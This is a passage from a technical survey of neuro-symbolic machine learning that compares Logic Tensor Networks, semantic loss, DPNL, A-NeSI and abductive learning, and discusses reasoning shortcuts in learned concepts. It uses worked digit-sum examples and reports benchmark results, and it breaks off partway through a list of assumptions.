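Li and colleagues demonstrate Scallop on a small version of the game PacMan, in which a player has to reach a flag without meeting an enemy. A neural network identifies what is in each cell of a 5 × 5 grid, and a few rules find a safe path. This system succeeded in 99.4% of tests after 50 training games, while a purely neural system that learned from whole images succeeded in 84.9% after 50,000. The neural system also had to learn how to plan a path, whereas programmers wrote the planning rules for Scallop, so the result mostly shows how much training correct rules can save.

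### Degrees of truth: Logic Tensor Networks

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which the 0.8 is a degree of truth. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, usually combine two degrees *a* and *b* with the product rules, ab for "and" and a + b − ab for "or". The software library that *LTNtorch* (2024) describes also offers two older sets of rules, named after the logicians Kurt Gödel and Jan Łukasiewicz. For the sentence "the digits are 1 and 2, or they are 2 and 1", they give different answers:

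| Method | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Product fuzzy logic | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The product rule for "or" gives the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs. It subtracts 0.56 × 0.06 = 0.0336 for the chance that both occur, but the two combinations here cannot both occur, so the result of 0.5864 is too low as a probability. Gödel logic takes the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or", so only the 0.7 for the second image affects its result. For "and", Łukasiewicz logic adds the two values and subtracts one, with a minimum of zero, so "2 and 1" gets a value of zero.

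These differences also affect learning. In the Gödel version, a small change to any number except the 0.7 leaves the result unchanged, so the network learns nothing about the first image from a training step on this example. Badreddine and colleagues call such operators "single-passing" and prefer the product rules partly for this reason.

Rewording a sentence can also change its fuzzy truth value, even when the meaning stays the same. If "the second image is a 2" has a truth value of 0.7, the product rules give "the second image is a 2 and the second image is a 2" a truth value of 0.49, although its probability is still 0.7. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, ran into this problem when they tried two fuzzy encodings of the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. One always had the value 1 and the other stayed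 within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything to learn from.

In practice, Logic Tensor Networks would state the digit-sum rule with "there exist": there exist two digits that sum to 3 and match the images. They compute "there exist" with a generalised mean,

((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where the *u* values are the degrees of truth of the *n* candidates. Four pairs of digits sum to 3, including "0 and 3" and "3 and 0", which have a value of zero here. With p = 1 the result is an ordinary average, 0.155. With p = 6 it is about 0.44, and as *p* increases further it approaches 0.56, the value of the best pair. Badreddine and colleagues got their best results by raising *p* from 1 to 6 during training. They concede that the value at p = 1 is fine for learning but means little as a statement about truth.

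"For all" works similarly, and *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses the same formula for data such as loan applications:

1 − (((1 − u₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − uₙ)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

If a rule holds completely in 99 cases and fails completely in one, then with *p* = 2 the statement that it holds for all 100 gets a value of 0.9, although in classical logic the statement is false. An auditor who saw "satisfaction 0.9" in a log would need to know *p* before concluding anything about exceptions.

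The networks still learn well. With 3,000 training examples of single-digit sums, Badreddine and colleagues report 93.5% accuracy, against 92.2% for DeepProbLog and 70.6% for a plain network without the addition rule. With 1,500 examples of two-digit sums, the figures were 88.2%, 87.2% and 2.1%, in the same order. Training got stuck in about one run in five, so they averaged the best 10 of 15 runs for their own system and for the plain network. They took the DeepProbLog figures from its paper. The small lead over DeepProbLog is therefore weak evidence that their system is more accurate, but the lead over the plain network is large enough to be convincing.

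### Rules as a training penalty: semantic loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. Xu and colleagues define the semantic loss of a rule as the negative logarithm of its weighted model count, up to a constant factor. In the example, one true-or-false symbol per image is enough, because an image that doesn't show a 1 must show a 2. The semantic loss of "the digits sum to 3" is then −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. It falls to zero when the network is certain of a combination that satisfies the rule. Engineers multiply it by a chosen weight and add it to the network's ordinary loss.

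DeepProbLog normally minimises the same negative logarithm, so on this example the two methods train the network identically. However, *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that semantic loss works only with propositional logic, which joins fixed true-or-false symbols, whereas DeepProbLog's rules can contain variables such as "any image X". After training, DeepProbLog continues to run its rules, while a network trained with semantic loss runs without them.

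The penalty helps most when labels are scarce or outputs have a complicated structure. With 100 labelled digits, it raised the accuracy of a simple network from 78.5% to 98.4%, because the requirement to choose exactly one class let the network learn from unlabelled images too. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a network had to mark the edges of a shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with some edges removed. The penalty raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. When a network had to rank four kinds of sushi by a person's preference, the share of valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. Even with the penalty, about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings broke the rule on which the network had trained.

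### Why exact counting is expensive

Checking one combination of digits takes a single addition, but the number of combinations grows from 100 for two one-digit numbers to 10¹⁶ for two eight-digit numbers.

In general, exact weighted model counting is #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions that are each quick to check, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. Weighted counting is #P-hard because it includes ordinary counting as a special case. If each of *n* symbols has probability 0.5, every interpretation has weight 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the weighted count by 2ⁿ gives the number of interpretations that make the sentence true. Even deciding whether any interpretation makes it true is NP-complete.

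Some problems may have shortcuts. For example, a program can add long numbers column by column, keeping only the probability of each carry, without listing combinations of digits. The digit-sum benchmark is therefore mainly a test of general-purpose methods that don't have this shortcut built in.

DeepProbLog's general method has four steps:

1. Grounding: working backward from the question, the program replaces variables with specific values and drops facts that cannot matter. For a sum of 3, it drops the digits 4 to 9.
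2. Translation: it writes the remaining rules as one true-or-false formula.
3. Compilation: it rewrites the formula as a circuit in which counting is easy.
4. Evaluation: it replaces each "or" in the circuit with addition and each "and" with multiplication, and inserts the probabilities.

Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate compilation with an alarm that sounds if there is a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2). A neighbour, Mary, calls if the alarm sounds and she hears it, which she does with probability 0.5. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would count the case of a burglary during an earthquake twice. The compiler therefore splits the "or" into two cases that cannot both occur: an earthquake, or a burglary without an earthquake. The probability of an alarm is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the probability of a call is half of that, 0.14.

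A pass up the circuit gives the probability, and a pass back down gives the derivatives used in training. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, and the program can reuse the circuit whenever the network's probabilities change. However, Marra and colleagues note that the circuit can be exponentially larger than the original formula, so compilation doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. Software such as KLay evaluates circuits faster on graphics processors, but it doesn't help when a circuit is too large to build.

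### Avoiding the full count

Sampling is the simplest alternative. A program draws a digit for each image from the network's probabilities, adds the two digits, and repeats. In 100 draws, about 62 pairs would sum to 3, with a typical error of about five pairs. Sampling works poorly when correct sums are rare. If an untrained network guessed two eight-digit numbers at random, their sum would be right on average at most once in 100 million draws, and the wrong guesses would give little information about which digits to change.

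A-NeSI, a method by van Krieken and colleagues, trains additional neural networks to predict the result of the count, using examples generated by running the rules on simulated inputs. These networks produce answers quickly, but nothing guarantees how close a particular answer is to the exact one.

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) searches the combinations and groups them where possible. It fixes one symbol at a time, and a procedure called an oracle checks whether the values so far already decide the answer. If the first digit is 5 and no second digit would give the required sum, an oracle that uses the rules of addition can reject all ten choices for that digit at once. A cruder oracle runs the ordinary addition program and reports "undecided" if it needs a digit that the search hasn't fixed.

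An approximate version can stop early and still give certified bounds. In the example, the bounds on the probability start at 0 and 1. The search might first check the cases in which the first image shows a 1. "1 and 2" succeeds, which raises the lower bound to 0.56. "1 and 1" fails, which lowers the upper bound by 0.24 to 0.76. If the search stops here, the answer is certain to lie between these bounds. They are 0.2 apart because that is the total probability of the unchecked cases, in which the first image shows a 2. Checking those two cases brings both bounds to 0.62. Keeping the top *k* proofs gives no such interval, because the error depends on the probability of the discarded proofs.

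### Measured speed and accuracy

Valentin and colleagues trained several systems to add two numbers of equal length. The table shows accuracy on new examples and the average time spent on symbolic reasoning per training example.

| Method | Two-digit numbers | Four-digit numbers | Eight-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0%, 0.030 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | Timed out |
| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
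| DeepProbLog | 91.0%, 0.48 s | Timed out | Timed out |
| Scallop, exact | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| Scallop, top *k* proofs | 82.6%, 0.024 s | Timed out | Timed out |
| A-NeSI, "explain" version | 89.5%, 0.021 s | 65.8%, 0.027 s | 70.2%, 0.035 s |

Stopping the search early made it about 23 times faster on four-digit numbers, with almost no loss of accuracy. A-NeSI can do better than its figures here suggest, because Valentin and colleagues trained it only briefly, for about as long as the other systems. Van Krieken and colleagues report 92.6% accuracy on four-digit numbers after longer training. On eight-digit numbers, where every system trained for longer, A-NeSI was over 50 times faster than DPNL and almost as accurate on average. Its accuracy also varied far less between runs, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 26 for DPNL.

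A search can also stop too early. When a model had to judge whether a 4 × 4 grid of digit images was a valid sudoku, its accuracy was 53% with a limit of 0.06 seconds per example, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 88% with a limit of 0.08 seconds. The bounds are correct in both cases, but at the shorter limit they are presumably too wide to guide learning. On 9 × 9 grids, which have 10⁸¹ possible combinations of digits, the exact search timed out. The early-stopping version reached 75.7%, against 72.3% for A-NeSI and 51.2% for an ordinary image network.

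Valentin and colleagues also tested a smaller problem, training systems to identify 11 plant species from a leaf's margin, shape and texture using a fixed decision tree. DPNL, the newest method, reached 80.8% accuracy in about 10 minutes. REINFORCE, a standard sampling method, was nearly as accurate and faster, reaching 79.6% in under 7 minutes, while another sampling method did no better than chance. DeepProbLog reached 43% in just over an hour. DPNL and DeepProbLog compute the same exact probability, so the gap between them probably comes from the training settings or the software rather than the logic.

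Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, found that the speed ranking of frameworks also depends on the kind of rule. Training on single-digit sums took 5.8 milliseconds per example in DeepProbLog and 6.5 in Scallop. The task of deciding whether an image contained a red shape above a blue circle needed a rule that considers every pair of objects in the image. On that task, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds and Scallop took 13.

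### What each design leaves to audit

A system that runs its rules at prediction time can record how it reached an answer. For the digit sum, the trace might be:

first image shows 1 (0.8), second image shows 2 (0.7) → sum is 3 (0.56)
first image shows 2 (0.2), second image shows 1 (0.3) → sum is 3 (0.06)

An auditor can check both additions and the total of 0.62, and can also correct a concept. If someone sees that the second image is a 1, the auditor can set the probability of that digit to 1, and the probability of a sum of 3 drops to 0.2. Scallop's default setting would omit the second line.

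A network trained with semantic loss leaves no such record. The rule influenced its weights, but no step in the computation corresponds to it, so an auditor can only test whether the outputs obey it. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A penalty only encourages compliance, because training can trade some violations for better results elsewhere. To enforce a rule, the system needs a component that checks, repairs or rejects outputs while it is in use.

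With DomiKnowS, a framework that Sinha and colleagues helped to compare, engineers can both train a network with penalties for breaking constraints and run an optimisation solver at prediction time to find the best output that obeys them. CCN+ modifies the network's last layer so that its outputs satisfy the stated requirements. In the grid experiment, a check of this kind could have blocked the 30% of outputs that weren't valid paths, but it could not have ensured that the remaining paths were the shortest.

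The rules of a Logic Tensor Network mainly shape its training, but a user can later query how far a rule holds on new data. A-NeSI can compute its final answer with either a neural network or the original rules. On the 4 × 4 sudoku task, the neural network scored 89.8% and the rules scored 89.7%, so an organisation that needs an audit trail has little reason to choose the neural network.

### Must the concepts be independent?

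Multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 assumes that the two images are independent. Marra and colleagues reject the criticism that this assumption is a limitation of all neuro-symbolic systems, calling it a misconception. In DeepProbLog the basic facts are independent, but the rules can create concepts that depend on one another. Suppose a second neighbour, John, hears the alarm with probability 0.4. Mary calls with probability 0.14 and John with probability 0.112. If their calls were independent, both would call about 1.6% of the time. They both call 5.6% of the time because the same alarm prompts both.

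Assuming independence restricts a network that outputs a separate probability for each concept. Suppose the evidence shows that two digits are either "1 and 2" or "2 and 1", with equal probability. A network with separate outputs cannot represent this. If it gives each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1 and a 0.5 probability of being 2, then "1 and 1" and "2 and 2" each get a probability of 0.25, and the probability that the digits sum to 3 is only 0.5. That probability can reach 1 only if the network becomes certain of one combination, which the evidence doesn't justify. Designers can avoid this problem by modelling the dependence directly, for example with Markov logic networks, which attach weights to rules that link several symbols. More recent systems use diffusion models for the same purpose. These methods make the joint distribution more realistic but can make inference more complicated.

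### Must the rules be differentiable?

Neural networks learn by following derivatives, and whole-number addition has none, since a digit cannot change from 1 to 1.001. DPNL can still train a network on addition without making the symbolic part fuzzy or neural. Its oracle can be any program that gives definite answers, because training only needs the derivative of the final probability with respect to the network's outputs. In the example, that probability is a sum of products of 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, which has simple derivatives.

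Other methods need no derivative of the final probability either. EM-NeSy, which Marra and colleagues also describe, uses the rules to infer labels. Given that the sum is 3, the probability of "1 and 2" is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. The network had predicted an 80% chance that the first image was a 1 and a 70% chance that the second was a 2, and it now trains on labels of 90% for both. If the inference is exact, this produces the same training step as differentiating the 0.62. Some methods call a solver several times with slightly altered inputs and estimate a direction for training from the changes in its solutions. Abductive learning also infers labels from the rules, but by looking for a hypothesis about the digits that would explain the known sum.

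## How can abduction train a neural network from rules?

Abductive learning trains a neural network on labels that a program infers from rules. It suits tasks where people know each example's final answer and the rules that lead to it, but nobody has labelled the concepts in between. *Abductive learning* (Zhou, 2019) introduced the framework, and *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested it on handwritten equations.

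### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The network guesses a label for each concept in an example.
2. A program checks whether these labels and the knowledge base together entail the known answer.
3. If they do not, abduction lists the labellings that would.
4. The program selects one labelling from the list, and the network trains on it as if a person had supplied it.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Abductive Learning*, call the list in step 3 the abduction space and define it as

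S = {z : z ∧ KB ⊨ y},

where z is a labelling, KB is the knowledge base, y is the known answer and ⊨ means "entails". Their selection rule chooses the z in S with the smallest value of

1 − p₁(z₁) · p₂(z₂) · … · pₘ(zₘ),

where each p is the probability that the network gives to one label. In other words, it picks the labelling that the network already rates as most probable.

In the digit-sum example, S contains the four pairs of digits that sum to 3. The selection step chooses "1 and 2", which has a probability of 0.56, over "2 and 1", which has 0.06. The network had already predicted "1 and 2", so training increases its confidence in that prediction. If the known sum were 4, the prediction would be wrong. The only pair that sums to 4 and has a non-zero probability is "2 and 2", at 0.14, so the network would be trained to classify the first image as a 2 instead of the 1 it had predicted.

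Selecting a single labelling discards the probabilities the network assigned to the others. *Ambiguity-Aware Abductive Learning* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes A³BL, which keeps all the candidates and weights them by probability. In the example, the network would train on both pairs, with weights of about 0.90 and 0.10, as in EM-NeSy. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) shows that training on exact weights of this kind has the same objective as semantic loss. This soft version of abductive learning is therefore close to the probabilistic methods, while hard selection needs only the best candidate, not the weights of all of them.

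### How an early mistake grows

Suppose that the images show a 1 and a 2, but that a network early in training gives a probability of 0.55 to a 2 in the first image and 0.55 to a 1 in the second. The wrong pair, "2 and 1", then has a probability of 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, and the right pair has about 0.20. Hard selection trains the network on the wrong pair as though that pair were certain.

Keeping both candidates makes the mistake smaller but doesn't reverse it. The weights are about 0.60 and 0.40, so the network trains towards 60% confidence in each wrong label, up from 55%. If it matched its targets exactly in every round, its confidence in the wrong labels would rise from 55% to 60%, then 69%, 83% and 96%.

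Other examples can stop this. If two images of a 1 have a known sum of 2, and the network considers only 1 and 2 plausible labels for each image, the only candidate left is "1 and 1", which corrects the error. Whether training recovers depends on how many such examples there are and how heavily they are weighted.

### The handwritten-equation experiment

Dai and colleagues drew on the work of Charles Bowditch, who deciphered numbers in a Mayan calendar by guessing the values of unknown hieroglyphs and checking whether the resulting dates agreed. In their puzzle, a system is given a row of images, each showing 0, 1, + or =, and is told only whether the whole equation is correct. The knowledge base contains the rules that an equation has the form X + Y = Z and is calculated digit by digit from the right. It leaves out the results of 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 1, so the system must infer the rules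 of the operation as well as the symbols. There are 24 ways to match the network's four outputs to the symbols and 64 possible sets of rules, which makes 1,536 combinations.

An untrained network might read five images as "11111", which cannot be an equation. The program blanks out the second and fourth symbols, and abduction fills them in to give "1+1=1" and a new rule that 1 + 1 is 1. That rule is false in ordinary arithmetic but consistent with the example. The program therefore repeats the process on many small samples and keeps 50 of the resulting rule sets. A second network then learns to combine their outputs.

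The program may revise only a few symbols at a time. Without a limit, it could blank out every symbol and produce an equation unrelated to the images. An earlier version of the work, *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018), set the limit at two.

The full training set had 6,600 equations, 300 for each length from 5 to 26 symbols. A smaller set had the 1,200 equations of up to eight symbols. Abductive learning did about equally well with either set and clearly beat three kinds of neural network, whose accuracy fell towards chance as the equations got longer. In the 2018 version, a system trained on equations of up to eight symbols stayed above 80% accuracy on equations of up to 26. This is good evidence that it had learned rules and not just patterns in short equations.

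Forty volunteers did worse than the system, but each saw only ten equations, so the comparison is rough. They said they could easily tell the symbols apart, and Dai and colleagues suggest that people are more prone to mistakes when checking logical consistency.

In a second task, a system judged whether chess pieces, drawn as handwritten digits, stood in permitted positions. Abductive learning was about 98% accurate, compared with 74% for an image network. Here the programmers supplied the full rules of chess, so the comparison mostly measures the value of knowing them.

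### Sentencing for theft

Hu and colleagues also tested abductive learning on 687 real court judgments. A language model reads each judgment and predicts sentencing factors, such as voluntary surrender or a repeat offence, and legal rules convert these factors into a sentence length. A lawyer could check the factors against the judgment, but would have none to check if the model predicted the sentence directly.

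When half of the data was available for pre-training, the standard method reached an F1 score of 0.910, and an improved version reached 0.920 with about a third less text. F1 balances false alarms against missed cases. The difference between the two scores is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also didn't include a system without rules, so it doesn't show how much the law added to what the language model could do alone.

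### When there are too many candidates

With *m* concepts and *N* possible labels for each, the abduction space can contain up to Nᵐ labellings. Rules and answers reduce that number, but often not by enough. If two two-digit numbers sum to 86, there are still 87 possible pairs, from 0 + 86 to 86 + 0, and only one matches the images.

Hu and colleagues reduce the abduction space by introducing the rules in stages. Their curriculum groups rules that depend on one another and starts with the simplest group, using only examples whose concepts those rules cover. Training moves to the next group once the network identifies every concept in the current one better than chance. The upper limit they prove on training time grows with the square of the size of the abduction space, so a space one tenth the size lowers the limit a hundredfold. The proof assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't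 have, so the limit is only a rough guide to practice.

The table shows accuracy and training time for sums in which small photographs of objects stand for the digits. The hexadecimal version has 16 digits instead of ten.

| Task | Standard method | A³BL | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal, one digit | 70.1%, 13 min | 72.1%, 21 min | 71.8%, 16 min |
| Decimal, four digits | 73.1%, 254 min | 73.3%, 291 min | 76.3%, 133 min |
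| Hexadecimal, one digit | 60.9%, 21 min | 22.5%, 31 min | 63.0%, 16 min |
| Hexadecimal, three digits | 64.1%, 100 min | 65.8%, 110 min | 66.7%, 56 min |

The curriculum roughly halves the training time on the longer sums but improves accuracy by only about three percentage points. It helps most on a chess task, where it raises accuracy from 73.8% to 86.8%. The only known answer in that task is whether any piece attacks another, and a yes-or-no answer rules out very little. A³BL performs very poorly on single hexadecimal digits, so keeping every candidate isn't always safer than choosing one.

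Teaching concepts in stages means someone has to pick examples that contain only the concepts introduced so far, and that seems to require some knowledge of the labels the system is supposed to infer. In digit addition, for example, a sum of 1 can only come from a 0 and a 1, but a sum of 9 could involve any digit.

### Finding the errors faster

Many versions of abductive learning don't list the whole abduction space. They guess which labels are wrong, blank them out and use a solver to fill the gaps, as in the equation experiment. A sudoku grid has 81 cells, so there are 2⁸¹ sets of cells that might be wrong. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the original search could need more than a billion queries to the knowledge base for one puzzle.

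An alternative, abductive reflection, gives the network a second output that flags its own probable errors. Training rewards the network for flagging cells whose removal makes the rest of the grid more consistent with the rules, and penalises it for flagging too many. The solver then needs to run only once. The final grid also records whether each cell came from the network or the solver, which is useful to an auditor.

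With flags, the system solved 97.4% of sudoku puzzles completely, compared with 55.6% for the same network without them. However, an ordinary solver working alone solved all of them in about the same time, so there is little reason to use a network for puzzles already in symbolic form.

The method is more useful when the puzzle consists of handwritten digits. A network that reads each digit with 99.6% accuracy will read all 81 cells correctly only about 72% of the time, and a solver often cannot recover from a misread digit. A network of that accuracy followed by a solver solved 67.8% of the puzzles, while abductive reflection solved 77.8%, or 93.5% when its image network was pretrained. By checking labels against the rules, abductive reflection flagged 99% of the errors, while flagging the labels the network was least confident about caught 83%.

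Jia, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction*, use a separate network to estimate the probability that each symbol is wrong. If the estimates for three symbols are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the most probable case is that only the third is wrong (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432), followed by the case that none is wrong (0.288). An efficient algorithm lists the most probable cases in order, and the program queries the knowledge base about only the first five. Earlier methods often made hundreds of queries.

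Under that five-query limit, the method reached 96.7% on equations made of handwritten digits, compared with 71.5% for abductive reflection and 61.2% for the search method from the original experiment. On another set of handwritten symbols, the method led abductive reflection by less than one point. The original search method was also at a disadvantage because its designers never meant it to work with so few queries.

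### Incomplete and wrong rules

A faster search cannot fix a flawed knowledge base. Jia and colleagues point out that when rules are missing, accuracy depends partly on whether the inferred rules happen to be correct. They also tested complete knowledge bases that stored every possible fact, but concede that simple text matching would then be enough. They prefer to measure how well the network agrees with the knowledge base, which is a fair way to test a search algorithm but does not help an auditor determine whether the rules themselves are correct.

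In *Safe Abductive Learning in the Presence of Inaccurate Rules*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2024) found that enough false rules made abductive learning less accurate on a noughts-and-crosses task than a plain network trained only on the images. False rules can be hard to spot because they sometimes give the right answer. For example, if the knowledge base for adding digits also contains a multiplication rule, two 2s make 4 under either rule.

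Yang and colleagues give each doubtful rule a weight of 0.5 and let training adjust it. Rules that fit the network's interpretation of the data gain weight, and the system discards those that end below 0.5. The system can tolerate at least twice as many wrong rules as right ones. But the network and the rules correct each other, so one of them has to be roughly right from the start. In these experiments, the network had some prior training.

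In *A rule-general abductive learning by rough sets*, Guo and Li (2023) instead score a rule by how often its conclusion holds in the examples that meet its conditions, and correct or delete the rule if its score is too low. Some of those examples have labels that the system inferred using the old rules, so an error in the rules can also distort their scores.

### Which explanation does training settle on?

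Even with perfect rules, several labellings may fit all the known answers. Gao and Jiang studied which one the network learns and when it becomes fixed. Their analysis centres on the probability that the network's labels satisfy every constraint, which was 0.62 in the original digit-sum example. If this probability exceeds one half and any two acceptable labellings differ in at least two places, further training of the kind they analyse cannot change the learned labelling.

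The network that leaned toward the wrong pair gives a sum of 3 a probability of 0.505, just above the threshold. To switch to the right pair, it would have to pass through a point where it rated one image as equally likely to be a 1 or a 2. At that point the probability of a sum of 3 is 0.5, whatever probabilities the network gives the other image. If the pair is the only training example, training in small enough steps only raises the probability of a sum of 3, so the network cannot get back to 0.5. With more examples, training raises the product of their probabilities, so the choice usually becomes final later.

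Gao and Jiang tested this on 24 photographs of birds and cats in six groups of four, telling the system only how many cats each group contained. Those counts fit 9,216 different labellings. They trained 96 models, varying the starting point and how an update for one image affects the others. All 96 matched every count, but 93 mislabelled at least one photograph. Once a model had passed the threshold, Gao and Jiang tried to alter its labels by changing the training method, but all 288 attempts failed.

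Training can go wrong even when only the true labelling fits. In another experiment, some pairs of photographs showed the same kind of animal, which settled both labels, and others showed one of each kind. When the mixed pairs carried 90% of the weight in training, all 96 models learned every label correctly. At 98%, 25 of them got every label backwards and did not recover, although this violated the count for every same-animal pair. Weighting all pairs equally would give the mixed pairs about 89% of the total, so the failure required deliberately skewed weights.

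The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, also affected the result. Gao and Jiang trained full image networks on 1,024 photographs with two standard optimisers, SGD and Adam. In 28 cases, the SGD and Adam runs started from the same network and matched every count, but their labellings always differed, typically on about 90 photographs. On new photographs, all these networks were less accurate than networks trained on the true labels, and the gap was larger for networks that had mislabelled more training photographs.

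## Do the learned symbols mean what their names say?

Reasoning shortcuts, such as reading a pedestrian as a red light, are failures of symbol grounding, which means connecting symbols to the things they stand for. Engineers name the symbols when they write the rules, but a network trained only on final answers has to learn what each symbol means from those answers, and several meanings may fit them equally well. Similar mismatches arise when software links a clinical phrase to the wrong medical term, or when a formal statement differs from the theorem its author intended.

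### A rule change exposes the error

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the driving example in which the network outputs "red light" whenever the camera shows a red light or a pedestrian. An emergency rule then lets the car go through red lights if no pedestrian is in the road.

| In front of the car | Network's output | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
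|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | go (wrong) |
| Both | red light | stop | go (wrong) |

To state the problem formally, let c be the true combination of concepts in an image, and let β be the rules, which map concepts to an answer. The network has learned a relabelling α, so it outputs α(c) instead of c. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, state the condition for a shortcut as

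β(α(c)) = β(c).

If this holds for every combination in the training data, the network gets every training answer right. Any score based on those answers will then be the same as for a network that has learned the intended concepts.

### Two bits and their exclusive-or

A smaller example has two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The only known answer is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 makes no mistakes:

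| True bits | Exclusive-or | Network's reading | Exclusive-or of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The table covers every possible combination, so more training images would not help.

A network that processes both images together could map each of the four combinations to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 relabellings. The answers stay right only if "0, 0" and "1, 1" each map to one of those two, and "0, 1" and "1, 0" each map to one of the other two. Sixteen relabellings do this, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to read each image separately with the same weights, only the correct reading and the flip are left.

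When M combinations of symbols share an answer, each can be relabelled as any of the M without changing that answer, so there are Mᴹ possible relabellings. Under the ordinary driving rule, three of the four combinations of red light and pedestrian require stopping. This allows 3³ = 27 relabellings, of which 26 are wrong.

Gaps in the training data also create shortcuts. Suppose a digit-sum system sees only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, if the network reads each image separately. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a network that sees both images together could output "8 and 2" for every pair that sums to 10.

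Weaker supervision allows even cruder solutions. Marra and colleagues describe a task with three images of digits and only the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by labeling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. Similarly, a network can satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of shortcut.

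### How common are shortcuts?

Researchers usually study shortcuts with rsbench, a set of tasks that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. The tasks cover driving, logical patterns and arithmetic with handwritten digits. In the driving task BDD-OIA, a system has to use about 20 concepts to decide from a dashcam image which of four actions are allowed. Bortolotti and colleagues tested models with and without symbolic rules and called learning good concepts "a far-from-solved problem".

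In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) report DeepProbLog's average F1 score for concepts on two of the tasks. It was only 4% on a digit-sum task whose training pairs were either all even or all odd digits, and 25% on a task about patterns of coloured shapes. These are very poor results for a system whose main attraction is that people can read its concepts. Gao and Jiang's experiment with photographs of birds and cats suggests the same problem.

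In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) counted how many wrong assignments of concepts satisfy the constraints of eight tasks. Their search stopped at 10,000. The last column excludes assignments that give two concepts the same name.

| Task | Wrong assignments | One-to-one only |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 1 | 1 |
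| Sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 35 | 1 |
| Systems of digit equations | 4 | 0 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Objects in 3D scenes | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Driving, BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Driving, SDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The second row is easy to check by hand. The training sums determine 0 and 1, and the other digits appear only in 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums also hold if 2, 3 and 4 are read as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Neither reading is one-to-one, because each gives two digits the same name.

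The counts for the last four tasks are probably higher than they would be in normal training, because Takemura and colleagues derived the constraints from only two to eight synthetic examples per task. A full training set would rule out more assignments. A count of possible shortcuts also doesn't show how often training ends in one. The designers of rsbench chose tasks that have shortcuts, and Marconato and colleagues concede that the frequency of shortcuts in real applications is difficult to gauge.

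### When do correct answers guarantee correct concepts?

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, proved a guarantee of this kind. For a system with fixed rules, it needs four assumptions:

1. The concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the answer.
2. Each image has exactly one true combination of concepts.
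3. The rules give exactly one answer for each combination.
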